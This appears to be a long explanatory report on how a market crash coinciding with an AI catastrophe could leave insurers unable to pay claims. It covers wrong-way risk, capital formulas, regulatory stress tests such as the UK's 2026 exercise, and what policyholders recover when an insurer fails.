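Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in any year is 1%, and the chance of a crash that cuts the insurer's assets by 25% is 5%. The catastrophe brings $8 billion of claims. As before, the insurer can survive either event alone, but if both happen it pays 88 cents on the dollar.

If the two events are independent, the chance of both in one year is 0.05%, or once in 2,000 years. Then 5% of AI catastrophes coincide with a crash, so AI claimants recover on average 99.4% of what the insurer owes them.

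Now suppose that markets crash in 60% of AI catastrophes, while the overall chance of a crash stays at 5% and the chance of an AI catastrophe stays at 1%. The chance that the insurer fails rises twelvefold, to 0.6%, and the average recovery rate on AI claims drops to 92.9%.

Claims on the $10 million policy average $100,000 a year. The table shows how much of this the insurer would leave unpaid on average. It also shows the unpaid amount for a fire policy of the same size, with the same 1% chance of a claim, where the fire is unrelated to AI or the market.

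| Expected unpaid claim per year | Crashes unrelated to AI catastrophes | Crashes in 60% of AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million fire policy | $6 | $71 |
| $10 million AI policy | $588 | $7,059 |

The two policies have the same average claim and the same insurer, so the difference in their value comes entirely from covariance. The AI policy has some covariance even if crashes are unrelated to AI, because this insurer fails only in years with an AI catastrophe. A hurricane insurer's customers face the same accumulation risk. The link between AI catastrophes and crashes takes another $6,471 a year off the policy's value, or about 6.5% of the average claim.

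The $7,059 annual loss is an average. The business would lose about $1.2 million roughly once in 167 years and nothing in the other years.

### How banks make the same calculation

Banks reduce the value of a contract by an amount called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) because the counterparty might default. Brigo and Vrins (2016) set out the calculation in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*. For each date before the contract ends, the bank estimates how much the counterparty would owe if it defaulted then. The bank multiplies this amount by the probability of default on that date and by the share it would not recover, then discounts the results and adds them up.

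If default is unrelated to the amount owed, the bank can use the average amount owed in all circumstances, but with wrong-way risk that average is too low. In the example, the business's claims average $100,000 over all years but $10 million in years when the insurer fails. Multiplying $10 million by the 0.6% chance of failure and the 11.8% unpaid share gives $7,059, the same as the covariance formula.

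*Value Adjustments and Dynamic Hedging of Reinsurance Counterparty Risk* (Ceci, Colaneri and colleagues, 2019) applies CVA to an insurer that buys reinsurance. In the paper, the insurer's loss when the reinsurer defaults is the cost of replacing the contract, minus whatever the insurer recovers. Wrong-way risk then means that the contract is worth more, on average, when the reinsurer defaults than at other times.

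Ceci and colleagues model two reasons for this. Claims and the reinsurer's risk of default may rise together, and the default may make reinsurance scarcer and raise the price of a replacement. In their simulations, the price rise had a much larger effect on CVA. They chose the size of the price rise, so the result doesn't show how much prices would rise in practice.

A policyholder with no claim can still lose money when its insurer fails, because it has to buy new cover. The table above does not include this cost, which could be high after an AI catastrophe, since other insurers would probably be raising premiums or excluding AI.

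Wrong-way risk can also matter for much simpler contracts. In *Analytical valuation of vulnerable derivative claims with bilateral cash flows*, Miguélez and Buescu (2024) calculate that it can change the value of an agreement to trade shares at a fixed price on a future date by 1% of the contract's size. They assumed milder conditions than those in the collapse of the investment firm Archegos.

### Why the correlation looks small

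In the example, the chance of failure rises twelvefold, yet the correlation between the two events is only about 0.25, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always happen together. Even if every AI catastrophe caused a crash, the correlation would be only 0.44, because four out of five crashes would have other causes.

The correlation of 0.25 is the covariance of the two events divided by the product of their standard deviations, which measure how much each varies. The covariance is the chance that both events happen minus what that chance would be if they were independent, or 0.6% − 0.05% = 0.55%. The product of the standard deviations is about 2.17%.

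Miguélez and Buescu's model produces similarly modest figures. They assume that a share falls 15% whenever either party to the contract defaults. Even so, the correlation between the share price and default is only about −0.13 to −0.21, depending on how likely a default is. Someone who saw only the correlation might not realise that the share falls at every default.

Turlakov (2012), in *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments*, argues that correlations between different markets are unstable and describe ordinary conditions better than disasters. Turlakov instead asks how many times likelier a disaster becomes once the counterparty has defaulted, and suggests rough values of 1, 10 and 100 for low, medium and high wrong-way risk. The equivalent multiplier in the AI example is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. It would reach its maximum of 20 (100% divided by 5%) if markets crashed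 in every AI catastrophe.

In Turlakov's examples, the effect varies greatly between contracts. In one, a bank had agreed to pay a company a fixed interest rate for ten years and receive a floating one. Adding the possibility that the government would default and interest rates would jump by five percentage points raised the CVA from 0.078% to 0.127% a year. For a currency contract, adding a 40% devaluation raised it only from 0.82% to 0.87%. Turlakov set the multiplier at 1 in both cases, so the increases came from including a disaster that the basic model had left out. An insurer whose model includes no AI catastrophe could make a similar mistake before it considers the correlation.

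Insurers' capital rules also express links between risks as correlations, so a low correlation in those rules does not by itself mean that two losses will rarely coincide.

### When a crash decides whether the insurer survives

The example insurer can pay up to $12.5 billion of AI claims if its assets keep their value, but only $5 billion if they fall by 25%. If claims are between those two amounts, the insurer becomes insolvent only if the crash happens. The table shows what claimants receive for different amounts of AI claims, and how much the average recovery rate falls if crashes happen in 60% of AI catastrophes instead of 5%.

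| AI claims ($bn) | Recovery rate without a crash | Recovery rate with a crash | Average if crashes are unrelated | Average if crashes happen in 60% of catastrophes | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 100% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 92.9% | 6.5 |
| 12.5 | 100% | 75% | 98.8% | 85% | 13.8 |
| 20 | 80% | 60% | 79% | 68% | 11 |
| 40 | 52.2% | 39.1% | 51.5% | 44.3% | 7.2 |
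| 100 | 25.5% | 19.1% | 25.2% | 21.7% | 3.5 |

The correlation costs claimants most when AI claims total $12.5 billion, exactly the insurer's surplus. The insurer then has just enough to pay everyone in full if its assets keep their value, but any loss on them leaves it short.

With $40 billion of claims, the insurer fails however the market performs. Claimants lose about 48 cents on the dollar because the claims are so large, and a crash takes another 13 cents, a quarter of what they would otherwise have received. Even if the insurer had kept all its money in cash, it would have paid only about half of what it owed. Safer investments can prevent insolvency in the middle range of losses, but very large losses require more capital or less generous policies.

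A typical casualty insurer would probably lose much less than 25% of its assets in a crash. The 27% fall in US shares in the Cambridge database scenario would reduce its assets by about 5%. If the example insurer's assets fell by 5%, it could pay up to $11 billion of AI claims, so it would pay $8 billion of claims in full. The crash would affect whether it could pay in full only if claims were between $11 billion and $12.5 billion.

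The correlation therefore probably reduces the value of a typical casualty insurer's policy by much less than 6.5%. The reduction could be larger if the insurer had a thinner surplus, large stock holdings, or guarantees on data-center debt that fell due in the same year.

### Why a shortfall can cost more than its average

Losing $1 million hurts a business more if it has $2 million left than if it has $20 million. *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk* (Biffis and Millossovich, 2011) describes three ways in which an insurer's default harms its customer. The customer receives less than the insurer promised, has wasted some of the premium, and may suffer both losses when the customer is already short of money.

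Suppose a business has a net worth of $4 million, apart from the $10 million loss that its policy covers. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. On that assumption, the business would pay about $8,400 a year to remove the 0.6% risk that its insurer pays only 88 cents on the dollar. That is about 19% more than the $7,059 that the business would lose on average from the underpayment.

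Suppose the catastrophe also costs the business $2 million in sales that no policy covers. The business would have $2 million left if the insurer paid in full, but only about $800,000 if the insurer failed. It would now pay about $21,000 a year to remove that risk, three times the average loss. The insurer's accounts and the size of the claim are the same as before, but the business needs the money more.

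Many businesses could be in the second position after an AI catastrophe, because customers would cut spending and banks would be reluctant to lend. A company whose shares or data centers had lost value would need reliable insurance more than most.

### How much cover to buy from an insurer that might not pay

In the standard theory of insurance, a risk-averse buyer should insure fully if the premium equals the average payout. This no longer holds if the insurer might fail. As Doherty and Schlesinger wrote in 1990, "A nonzero probability of default renders most of the standard insurance results invalid" (quoted in Liang, Ren and Zou, 2025, *Optimal Reinsurance under Endogenous Default and Background Risk*).

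Doherty and Schlesinger assumed that buyer and insurer both know the probability of default, that this probability doesn't depend on how much cover the buyer chooses, and that a defaulting insurer pays nothing. The buyer has either no loss, a loss on which the insurer pays, or a loss on which it defaults, and chooses what share of the loss to insure. Under these assumptions, insuring the whole loss is never the buyer's best choice.

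For example, suppose a homeowner has a 10% chance of losing a house, and the insurer would fail to pay for one such loss in ten. The insurer pays in 9% of years, so a fair price for each dollar of cover is 9 cents. A fully insured homeowner who gives up the last dollar of cover saves 9 cents every year and loses a dollar in 9% of years, so they break even on average. But in 1% of years they lose the house and receive nothing, and the 9 cents is worth most to them in those years. They are therefore slightly better off with less than full cover.

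*Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1987) uses essentially the same model to show that more risk-averse people may buy less insurance. In its simulation, the chance of a loss was 20% and the premium was 30% above the average payout. If the insurer always paid, the best share of the loss to insure rose from 52% to 95% as the buyer became more risk-averse. If the insurer failed to pay for one loss in ten, the best share peaked at about 77% and then fell, because very risk-averse buyers worried most about losing both the house and the premium.

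Schlesinger and Schulenburg warned against overstating this result, because the simulation produced it only with unusually cautious buyers and a chance of non-payment that they thought unrealistically high. In the AI example, the insurer fails to pay in full after 60% of catastrophes, far more often than in their simulation, but it still pays 88 cents on the dollar instead of nothing. The case for buying less cover is therefore weaker than one would conclude from the 60% alone.

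They also found that the usual advice to insure fully at a fair price holds again if the insurer refunds the premium whenever it fails to pay a claim. Refunds could work when the insurer and customer dispute what a policy covers, but an insolvent insurer may not have the money for them.

Disagreement about the risk of default can also reduce the amount of insurance people buy. In *Optimal Insurance With Divergent Beliefs About Insurer Total Default Risk*, Cummins and Mahul (2003) assume that a defaulting insurer pays nothing, but let the buyer and the insurer disagree about how likely default is. A buyer who is more pessimistic than the insurer should insure less than a dollar of each extra dollar of loss above the deductible (the part of a loss that the buyer bears first), while a more optimistic buyer should insure more than a dollar.

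This could easily happen with AI insurance. If the insurer believes that crashes are unrelated to AI catastrophes, it values the $10 million policy at $99,400 a year before expenses and profit. A buyer who expects crashes in 60% of catastrophes values the average payout at $92,900. Even if they agreed about everything else, they would be $6,500 apart on the price.

### When the chance of default depends on the loss

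Under wrong-way risk, the insurer should be more likely to fail after a large loss, so a fixed chance of default doesn't describe the risk well. Biffis and Millossovich therefore let the insurer's assets vary and assume that it defaults when those assets and the premium can't cover the claim. The buyer then receives a fraction of what the insurer has, and bankruptcy costs take the rest.

Without bankruptcy costs, the risk of default has little effect on how much insurance someone should buy. If the buyer's other wealth is unrelated to the loss, full cover is still best, because the buyer has a claim on whatever a failed insurer has left and the premium is lower to reflect the chance of default. This result depends on the lower premium, which buyers of AI insurance can't take for granted.

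With bankruptcy costs, the best contract always leaves some losses uninsured. If large losses tend to come when the buyer's other wealth is low, as they probably would in an AI catastrophe, the contract has a deductible. The buyer bears small losses in exchange for a lower premium, because the money saved will be more useful after a disaster. Biffis and Millossovich find that in several cases the buyer should also bear much of the largest losses, because the insurer is likely to default on them, and insure mainly the medium ones. Insurers often buy catastrophe reinsurance this way.

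Bernard and Ludkovski (2011), in *Impact of Counterparty Risk on the Reinsurance Market*, object that a reinsurer has many customers, so a single claim is unlikely to ruin it. They instead assume that the recovery rate tends to fall as the buyer's loss rises, partly because a large loss at one insurer often means large losses at others. An AI fault that hit thousands of businesses at once would fit this assumption well.

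Bernard and Ludkovski find that when the price reflects the risk of default, buyers want more cover for the largest losses but spend less on reinsurance overall. A buyer who expects to recover only part of a claim can make up some of the difference by arranging a larger promised payout. For example, someone who needs $10 million and expects to receive 88 cents on the dollar would want a promise of about $11.4 million. A promise larger than the loss would give the buyer a reason to exaggerate the loss or let it grow, so insurers normally refuse to make one. In Bernard and Ludkovski's model, the promise never exceeds the total loss, but above the deductible it can rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of loss.

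Asking for larger promised payouts would also work less well if everyone did it. If all the example insurer's AI customers asked for more, their total claims would rise from $8 billion to about $9.1 billion, and the insurer would pay about 85 cents on the dollar. A customer hoping for $10 million would receive $9.6 million, partly at the expense of people with fire claims.

If the insurer sets its price as if it could never default, very large losses become poor value to insure, because the buyer pays the full price for cover that probably won't pay in full. At that price, if a defaulting insurer pays nothing, Bernard and Ludkovski's formula reduces cover for the losses where default is most likely. The risk of default can justify either more or less cover for extreme losses, depending largely on whether the buyer gets a discount for that risk.

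Liang and colleagues consider a contract whose payout can depend on the reinsurer's finances as well as the loss. The reinsurer keeps some of its reserve in risky investments, so the reserve's future value is uncertain. Even if the premium only equals the average promised payout, the best contract caps the payment at whatever the reinsurer has available. The buyer loses nothing from the cap, because the reinsurer couldn't pay more anyway, and avoids both paying for cover the reinsurer can't provide and losing money in a default.

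Under that contract the reinsurer never defaults, but the buyer may receive too little to cover the loss. Both sides would also have to know the reinsurer's finances after the event, when its private loans might be hardest to value. Liang and colleagues find that if the payout depends only on the size of the loss, as in most ordinary contracts, even the best contract can leave some risk of default.

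### Why nobody can estimate these numbers yet

The probabilities in the example are invented, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small to count. Insurers therefore can't observe how often such catastrophes happen, how large the claims would be, how often markets would crash at the same time or how much a failed insurer would pay. They have long records of share prices, but those don't show how markets would react to one.

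It would take a long time to learn from data how often markets crash in a catastrophe. If catastrophes happened once a century, observing ten of them would take about 1,000 years. If markets crashed in six of the ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the average recovery rate in the example would be between about 90% and 97%.

Turlakov called it "challenging if not nearly impossible" to fit a model of wrong-way risk to a bank's full range of contracts. Banks have much better information than AI insurers do, because they can estimate the chance that a government defaults from the daily price of insurance against it. AI catastrophe risk has no comparable market.

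Peter and Ying found in *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* (2020) that people who dislike unknown probabilities should buy less insurance when they don't know the chance that the insurer won't pay. Under some conditions, however, more uncertainty about that chance increases the amount they should buy.

A buyer can still calculate a worst case for the correlation by assuming that every AI catastrophe coincides with a crash. With $8 billion of claims, the example insurer would then pay 88 cents on the dollar, 12 cents less than if the two never coincided. With $40 billion of claims, it would pay another 49 cents less. A buyer from this insurer would therefore learn more from a good estimate of the largest possible claims than from a precise correlation.

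## Do capital rules and stress tests count both losses at once?

Capital rules count both claims and investment losses, but they usually require less capital than the two would cost together, because very bad years for the two are unlikely to coincide. An insurer can therefore meet the rules and still fail in a double loss. Stress tests can combine the two losses directly. The closest test so far, a UK exercise in May 2026, combined a cyberattack with a fall in markets, and every insurer kept more capital than the law requires. No major supervisor appears to have tested an AI catastrophe that causes both losses.

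### How the formulas add up risks

Regulators calculate a charge for each risk, roughly what an insurer could lose from it in a very bad year. They then combine the charges into one requirement, which the insurer's capital (broadly, its surplus) must exceed.

The EU's rules, called Solvency II, aim to give an insurer enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Insurers can use their own models if their regulator approves. The rest use a standard formula from Annex IV of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). With only two charges, M for markets and C for claims, it comes to:

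Capital required = √(M² + C² + 2 × correlation × M × C)

With a correlation of 1, the requirement would be the full sum, M + C. The directive sets the correlation between market risk and non-life insurance risk at 0.25. It sets the correlation between non-life insurance risk and the default of counterparties such as reinsurers at 0.5, so the formula partly allows for reinsurers failing after heavy claims.

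The US formula for property and casualty insurers, known as risk-based capital, has no correlation table:

Capital required = R0 + √(R1² + R2² + R3² + R4² + R5² + Rcat²)

R1 is the charge for bonds, R2 for shares and property, and R3 for money that reinsurers and others owe. R4 covers reserves that turn out too low, R5 covers new policies priced too low, and Rcat covers natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. The formula squares these charges before adding them, which treats the risks as unrelated. Only R0, which mainly covers stakes in affiliated insurers, counts in full. An insurer whose capital falls below the formula's result must give its regulator a plan to restore it.

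Switzerland's test measures the average loss in the worst 1% of years. An insurer starts with a statistical model of its results, and may then have to add scenarios such as a pandemic or a market crash, each with its own probability and loss. If a scenario includes both claims and investment losses, the calculation counts them together.

### The example insurer passes

The example insurer has a surplus of $12.5 billion and would lose $7.5 billion in a market crash and $8 billion in an AI catastrophe. The table uses those losses as the insurer's capital charges. The Swiss row uses the earlier assumptions that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and that markets crash in 60% of AI catastrophes.

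| Method | Capital required ($bn) | Is $12.5bn enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two losses | 15.5 | No |
| European formula, correlation 0.25 | 12.26 | Yes |
| US formula, unrelated risks | 10.97 | Yes |
| Swiss method with the double loss as a scenario | 12.5 | Only just |

The insurer passes all three tests, but suffering both losses at once would leave it $3 billion short. It would fail the European formula only if the correlation were above 0.3.

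In the Swiss calculation, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.6% with both losses and the 0.4% with AI claims alone. The average loss in those years is 0.6 × $15.5 billion + 0.4 × $8 billion, or $12.5 billion. If crashes were unrelated to AI catastrophes, the same method would require only about $8.4 billion. The Swiss method therefore depends on someone thinking of the right scenario and giving it a reasonable probability.

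In this example, the European formula requires too little capital to meet its own standard, which is that an insurer should survive all but the worst year in 200. The double loss has a 0.6% chance, so it happens more often than once in 200 years, and the insurer would need the full $15.5 billion. The formula gives less because it is exact only for losses that follow something like a bell curve, and the example's losses are all or nothing. If the two events were unrelated, a double loss would happen once in 2,000 years and $8 billion would be enough. The formula would then require too much capital, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

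These calculations simplify the real rules, which have many more charges and adjustments. They also assume that the claims charge includes the AI catastrophe, which it may not. The US catastrophe charge covers natural disasters, and the European formula has charges for man-made disasters such as large fires but no separate one for a cyberattack or an AI failure. Insurers' other charges are based mostly on past results, which include no AI catastrophe. If the example insurer's claims charge were $4 billion instead of $8 billion, the European requirement would drop to $9.3 billion, a reduction almost as large as the one from the correlation.

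### Why regulators allow the discount

The gap between the sum of the charges and the requirement is called a diversification credit. In the example it is $3.2 billion under the European formula and $4.5 billion under the US one.

The credit is reasonable because two unrelated losses that each happen once in 200 years happen in the same year only once in 40,000 years. An insurer that held enough for both would be far safer than the rules intend, and its customers would pay for the extra safety. Suppose the example insurer raised another $3 billion to survive the double loss, and investors wanted a return five percentage points higher than the insurer could earn by putting their money in bonds. That would cost $150 million a year, nearly twice the $80 million average annual cost of its AI claims. The extra capital would also protect customers with other claims, but many of them might prefer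 a cheaper policy.

The credit also encourages insurers to spread their risks, which usually makes them safer, but it does harm when an insurer receives the credit for two risks that are really the same.

The US formula is more exposed to this problem because it treats bonds and shares as unrelated. If the example insurer's $7.5 billion investment loss consisted of $4 billion on shares and $3.5 billion on bonds, its requirement would fall from $10.97 billion to $9.6 billion, even though both investments could lose value in the same AI crash. The European rules, in the online rulebook of the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, also use a square root within market risk, but with a correlation of 0.75 between shares and the extra yield on corporate bonds. The combined market charge would then be about $7 billion, close to the full $7.5 billion.

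An insurer can get a diversification credit for guaranteeing and owning the same company's debt. For example, the credit insurer with $1 billion of surplus lost $800 million on guarantees and $400 million on bonds when ten data-center developers defaulted together. If its capital charges for the two risks equaled those losses, the US formula would require about $890 million of capital and the European one $980 million. Its surplus would meet either requirement but would not cover the $1.2 billion loss. A correlation meant for a typical insurer is much too low for this kind of exposure, which is called specific wrong-way risk.

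### What insurers' past results show

Insurers' bad years for claims have not usually been bad years for their investments. *Quantifying Correlations*, a study by Feng, Gunathilaka and Neghaiwi for the Casualty Actuarial Society, collected up to 30 years of results for 871 insurers around the world. For each company with enough data, it ranked the years by claims and by investment losses and measured how closely the two rankings matched. Scores range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical.

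| Comparison with investment losses | Companies | Average correlation | Middle half of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and costs, including changes to old reserves | 694 | −27% | −64% to 3% |
| Same, property and casualty insurers only | 280 | −18% | −50% to 7% |
| Same, reinsurers only | 103 | −11% | −50% to 20% |
| Current year's claims and costs only | 183 | −5% | −27% to 20% |

A higher number on either measure is bad for the insurer, so a negative correlation means the two kinds of loss tended to come in different years. By this evidence, the European formula's 0.25 is cautious, and even the US assumption of no correlation is slightly cautious.

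The −27% probably overstates how well the two risks offset each other, because it partly reflects two patterns that would not protect an insurer in an AI catastrophe. First, more than a third of the companies in that comparison were life and health insurers, which averaged −41%. Many life policies pay customers more when investments do well, so good markets can raise a life insurer's costs without any disaster. Second, casualty insurers tend to accept lower premiums when interest rates are high, because they earn more by investing the money. This makes claims higher relative to premiums in years of high investment income.

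Thirty years is also a short time to look for rare disasters. A once-in-200-years loss has only a 14% chance of occurring in that time. Adding hundreds of companies helps less than it seems, because they all went through the same crashes.

Feng and colleagues plotted every company's annual results to see whether investment losses and claims were linked in the most extreme years. They saw no link, but warned that the large number of points might be hiding one. They suggest adding scenarios with stronger links, or using a correlation from the upper end of the range instead of the average. For the current year's claims, a quarter of companies have a correlation of 20% or more. Using 20% instead of the average would raise the example insurer's requirement from $10.7 billion to $12 billion, which the insurer would still meet.

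Their preferred solution is to model the causes directly. An insurer would simulate economic growth, inflation and interest rates, then calculate both its claims and its investment results from them, so it wouldn't need to guess the correlation between the two. Many large insurers try to do this. For AI, the model would also have to simulate the accident and investors' reaction to it.

### Climate change as a parallel

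Climate change can also affect both sides of an insurer's accounts, and researchers have studied it for longer. Storms and fires raise claims (physical risk), and a rapid move away from fossil fuels could reduce the value of insurers' investments (transition risk). A single hurricane can damage insured homes and also reduce the value of an insurer's bonds that depend on mortgages on the same coast.

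In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, *Measuring the Climate Risk Exposure of Insurers*, Jung, Engle and colleagues (2023) estimated these risks from share prices. To measure physical risk, they built a portfolio of US property and casualty insurers' shares, giving more weight to companies that did more business in states with heavy past disaster damage. The portfolio fell after very costly disasters, as it should if it tracks physical risk. They then used how strongly each insurer's shares moved with the portfolio to estimate the insurer's capital shortfall in a severe climate shock. For transition risk, they used an earlier measure based on the same idea.

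Life insurers' expected capital shortfall in a severe transition rose by more than $150 billion, or about 28% of their market value, between 2019 and 2020, when fossil fuel prices collapsed. Climate stress alone accounted for more than $85 billion of the rise. The ten largest property and casualty insurers mostly had no expected shortfall, though physical climate stress would have cost them about $20 billion, or 8% of their market value, at the end of 2020.

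Jung and colleagues tested life insurers for transition risk, because they own far more assets, and property and casualty insurers for physical risk, because they pay for storms. They didn't test any insurer for both. The split would be the same for AI, since life insurers own most of the data-center debt and casualty insurers would owe most of the claims. The method could in principle capture both losses, because an insurer's share price falls whether investors expect higher claims or worse investments. A researcher could already estimate how insurers' shares respond to a fall in AI companies' shares. Estimating the effect of claims would be harder, because there is no record of AI disasters to show which insurers are most exposed.

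Supervisors often leave insurers out of climate stress tests. Jung and colleagues cite a review of 35 such tests in 23 jurisdictions, which found that only a third included insurers. The Bank of England's 2021 exercise, one of that third, asked insurers to estimate both claims and investment losses. However, its scenarios ran for 30 years, long enough for an insurer to change its prices and investments many times, whereas an insurer might have only days to respond to an AI catastrophe.

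### The UK's 2026 test

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a simulated crisis over three weeks in May 2026. It released news of invented disasters in stages, and insurers had to estimate their losses and decide how to respond. The test covered 25 large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, and more than 80% of UK general insurance, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026).

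The scenario included a market downturn, an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, a hurricane and a UK windstorm. The windstorm alone would cost insurers £12 billion to £16 billion and was at least a once-in-a-century event, according to *DyGIST 2026* (2026), notes for participants from the modelling company Verisk.

The cyberattack scenario came close to a double loss, because insurers faced claims and investment losses from the same cause. CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center* (2026) describes how criminals used AI to deceive people at a software company, then sent manufacturers ransomware disguised as an ordinary update. Production stopped across parts of North America and Europe, and the disruption spread to energy, telecommunications, shops and transport. In the second week, the PRA told insurers that the attack had caused a further market shock, with shares falling and borrowing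 costs rising most in manufacturing and in information and communications.

No insurer breached its legal capital requirement. The market downturn did more damage than any other event, reducing the sector's average capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%, a loss of nearly a third of the capital held above the requirement. Most participants would have breached their own stricter limits before taking any action to recover.

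This is reassuring about a fairly severe crisis, but less so about an AI catastrophe. In the scenario, AI helped the criminals, but the technology still worked and investors had no new reason to doubt its future profits. A fault in a widely used model could hit AI companies' shares and debt much harder. The PRA also designed the exercise mainly to see how well insurers manage a crisis, not how large a loss would ruin them.

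Business Quarter reports that reinsurance reduced the insurers' losses from the insured events by about 72%. On a loss of £100 million, reinsurers would pay £72 million and the insurer £28 million. If the reinsurers were in financial trouble and paid only 88% of their share, the insurer's cost would rise to about £37 million, an increase of nearly a third.

No reinsurer would have had to cover more than 10% of the insurers' total losses from any one event, so the sector could survive the failure of one. That spread would help less if a market crash weakened all the reinsurers together. Some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in their group, and it was unclear how much each would get if several had losses at once. Others planned to ask their parent company for money, but the test didn't check whether the parent would have any to spare.

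The cyberattack's total losses were fairly modest, but insurers' losses after reinsurance were in the same range as for the natural disasters, so reinsurance must have covered a smaller share of the cyber losses. Insurers' estimates of those losses varied considerably, because they had little past data and often didn't know which technology their customers depended on. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, also reported the weakness in cyber data. An insurer that can't tell which customers use the same software would probably struggle to tell which ones use the same AI model.

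The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that advises insurers, doubts that every future test will unfold in real time, because this one took so much work.

### Tests of a fall in AI investments

Other tests have looked at investment losses with little or no attention to AI claims. In EIOPA's 2024 test of 48 European insurance groups, a geopolitical conflict, rather than an AI accident, caused a market crash, raised claims costs and led customers to cash in their policies. The groups' capital fell from about 222% of the requirement to 123%, or to 140% after they took action to recover.

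The PRA's 2025 test also found that 11 large UK life insurers could survive a severe market shock. The rating agency Fitch agreed that they had plenty of capital, but warned that a real crisis could turn out differently because markets are more interconnected than the test assumed (Musselwhite, 2025, *PRA's LIST 2025 reinforces Fitch's view*). For example, a test can miss forced selling by several insurers if each company estimates its losses alone.

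The Bank of England is trying to capture those links in a test of private markets. The test involves 46 banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers, according to AJ Bell's *Private credit firms to begin stress-testing against global recession*. In the scenario, trade breaks down, technology parts become scarce and the world enters a deep recession. In the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, UK shares fall 35%, the extra yield on risky European company loans rises by 3.9 percentage points and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. Government bonds would probably lose value too, so they would not offset insurers' other losses.

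*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reported in October that AI companies lose value and AI development slows in this scenario. The results, due in 2027, should show whether insurers would sell private loans at the same time as everyone else. They won't show whether insurers could also pay for an AI accident, because the scenario's losses start with trade and geopolitics.

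The Bank's next test of this kind might focus on AI, though Rees's sources said that AI turmoil was one of several options and that the Bank had not decided. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, gives reasons to choose AI. It warns that the complex and circular financing of AI makes several weaknesses more likely to cause trouble at the same time, and that more capable AI agents are making cyberattacks and breakdowns a greater threat to the financial system. Results from a separate Bank test of a failure at a cloud provider are due in summer 2027.

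Insurers can combine the two losses themselves, without waiting for a supervisor to do it. The Bank of England expects UK insurers to run reverse stress tests, which start from the company's failure and work backwards to what could cause it. The example insurer would fail if it had $8 billion of AI claims and its assets fell by just over 15%. Its managers could then ask which AI accidents might cause both losses, without estimating a correlation. Large US insurers also assess their own risks each year, but they choose many of the scenarios themselves, so a regulator can't easily compare results between insurers.

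### Checking the ratings on data-center debt

US regulators are looking more directly at the debt that finances AI. The NAIC's review of data-center ratings covers whether tenants can pay, when they can leave their leases, and whether the builders have a history of delays and cost overruns, according to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026). Many projects received investment-grade ratings before construction finished.

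A bond's rating determines how much capital an insurer must hold against it. Since January 2026, the NAIC has been able to challenge and override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches (steps on the rating scale). If an agency rated a data-center bond A− and the NAIC thought it deserved BB+, which is four notches lower and below investment grade, the NAIC could override the rating. A life insurer's basic capital charge would then rise from about 1% of the bond's value to just over 3%. If the NAIC thought the bond deserved BBB−, only three notches lower, the A− rating would stand, even though the charge for a BBB− bond is more than twice the charge for an A− bond.

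A higher charge for investments would raise a casualty insurer's total requirement by much less than the increase in the charge, because of the square root in the US formula. Suppose an insurer has an $8 billion charge for claims and a $500 million charge for bonds. If regulators raised the bond charge by $1 billion, the insurer's total requirement would rise by only about $120 million. The effect would be larger for life insurers, since investments usually make up more of their requirement.

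Even correct ratings would not show which bonds depend on the same tenant. The US formula adds a charge for an insurer's largest borrowers, but ten project companies may count as ten separate borrowers even if one technology company pays all their rent.

The timing of a downgrade also matters. If the NAIC lowers a rating while markets are calm, the insurer can raise capital or buy something safer. If the NAIC waits until tenants start leaving, the insurer will need more capital just as its surplus is shrinking.

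## What would policyholders receive from an insurer that failed this way?

Most policyholders would probably receive most of what the insurer owed them, but some would wait years. Guaranty funds, which pay some claims on failed insurers, would cover most households' claims in full or nearly in full. They would pay little of a business's multimillion-dollar cyber claim, and nothing to a bank with credit insurance on data-center loans.

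### From intervention to liquidation

If an insurer's capital keeps falling after it first breaches the US rules, the regulator may take control of the insurer, and must do so if the capital falls below a further threshold. Insurers report these capital figures only once a year, so after a sudden catastrophe the regulator would have to demand newer ones.

The insurance commissioner of the insurer's home state takes control by asking a state court for a receivership order. *Insurance on Insurers* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes three forms of receivership. Conservation usually happens in secret and lasts up to a year, while the regulator works out how bad the insurer's finances are. Rehabilitation resembles Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company keeps operating while it tries to recover or winds down slowly. In liquidation, the court finds the insurer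 insolvent, and a receiver sells its assets and cancels its policies.

Guaranty funds normally start paying only at liquidation, which can be delayed for years. Penn Treaty, an insurer that had charged too little for long-term care policies, entered rehabilitation in 2009. Lawsuits helped delay its liquidation until 2017. In the meantime it paid claims in full, which used up nearly all its assets. Customers who needed care later had to rely on the guaranty funds, and the state regulator expected about half of them to have claims above the funds' limits. A quicker liquidation would have shared the losses more evenly.

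### Who gets paid first

Lenders that hold collateral can take it to recover their debts. The receiver uses what is left to pay the costs of the liquidation, and then to pay policyholders and any guaranty funds that have paid claims for them. Tax authorities, suppliers and other general creditors usually come later, and shareholders come last. UK and EU law also puts policyholders ahead of most ordinary creditors. An insurer with a claim on a failed US reinsurer usually ranks as a general creditor, behind any members of the public who bought policies directly from the reinsurer.

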